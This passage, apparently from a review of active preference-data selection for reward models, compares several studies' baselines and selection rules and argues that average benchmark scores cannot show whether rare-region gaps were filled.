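| Zhao and Jun | Pairs in an existing dataset | Random pairs and other selection rules | Better reward model accuracy and best-of-eight selection |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and responses from the current model | Random pairs from the current model | No consistent gain in win rate |
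| Asghari and colleagues | Responses from the current model | Offline training on the starting model's responses | Same win rate with a tenth of the choices |

The last two rows have very different baselines, which could explain why their results look contradictory. Oh and colleagues' random selection already benefited from on-policy sampling, while Asghari and colleagues' offline baseline did not. Both results would be consistent with a large gain from online training and a small one from exploration.

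The rules also measure different things. Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which reward heads disagree, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce. Oh and colleagues look for prompts with unpredictable responses. A request for a poem has thousands of good answers, so the responses are unpredictable even if the model has learned people's preferences exactly. Their second step then selects the pairs whose responses the model already scores furthest apart, so labeling them may only confirm what it has learned.

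The variety of the pool also matters. Thirty models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters produce very unequal responses, so a rule for selecting pairs can make a large difference. Samples from one small model resemble each other, so most pairs are about equally informative. Melikidze and colleagues found that keeping only the 15 largest models made the trained language model substantially worse, while using the five largest and five smallest together worked nearly as well as using all 30.

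Finally, the size of the trained part may matter. Zhao and Jun fitted a reward head to fixed embeddings in batches of 50 comparisons and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. With so few labels and nothing else changing, the benefit of choosing better pairs is easy to see. When a whole language model is trained on thousands of comparisons and may collapse on some runs, variation between runs could hide the same benefit.

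### What an average benchmark cannot show

None of these experiments reports accuracy in rare regions before and after collection, so none shows whether a method filled a gap. Suppose a rule raised accuracy from 50% to 90% in a region with 0.1% of a benchmark's items. The overall score would rise by only 0.0004, a fiftieth of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. A rule that moved labels out of the region and used them to raise accuracy everywhere else by one percentage point would look like a success.

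The Google DeepMind test has 1,000 prompts, so it contains about one from such a region. The same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the results, so if it is wrong about Welsh doses, a method that reproduces its errors exactly still gets a perfect score.

Breaking a benchmark into its published categories helps only a little. RewardBench 2 has six, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and all are far broader than a typical gap. Their scores are also noisy. When Melikidze and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.011 for the overall score but 0.019 to 0.072 for the categories. A researcher relying on a single run could easily conclude that a method had improved one category at the expense of another when neither had changed.

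Most benchmarks also compare only responses to the same prompt, so they miss errors in how a reward model scores responses to different prompts relative to each other. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's *Poolwise* (2026), the reward model that was most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set of responses across prompts than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating.

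Measuring gaps directly in these experiments would take few extra labels. Auditing 20 rare regions with 100 comparisons each would take 2,000 labels, about 3% of the roughly 60,000 comparisons in one of Melikidze and colleagues' datasets. The same labels could be reused for every selection rule in the study.
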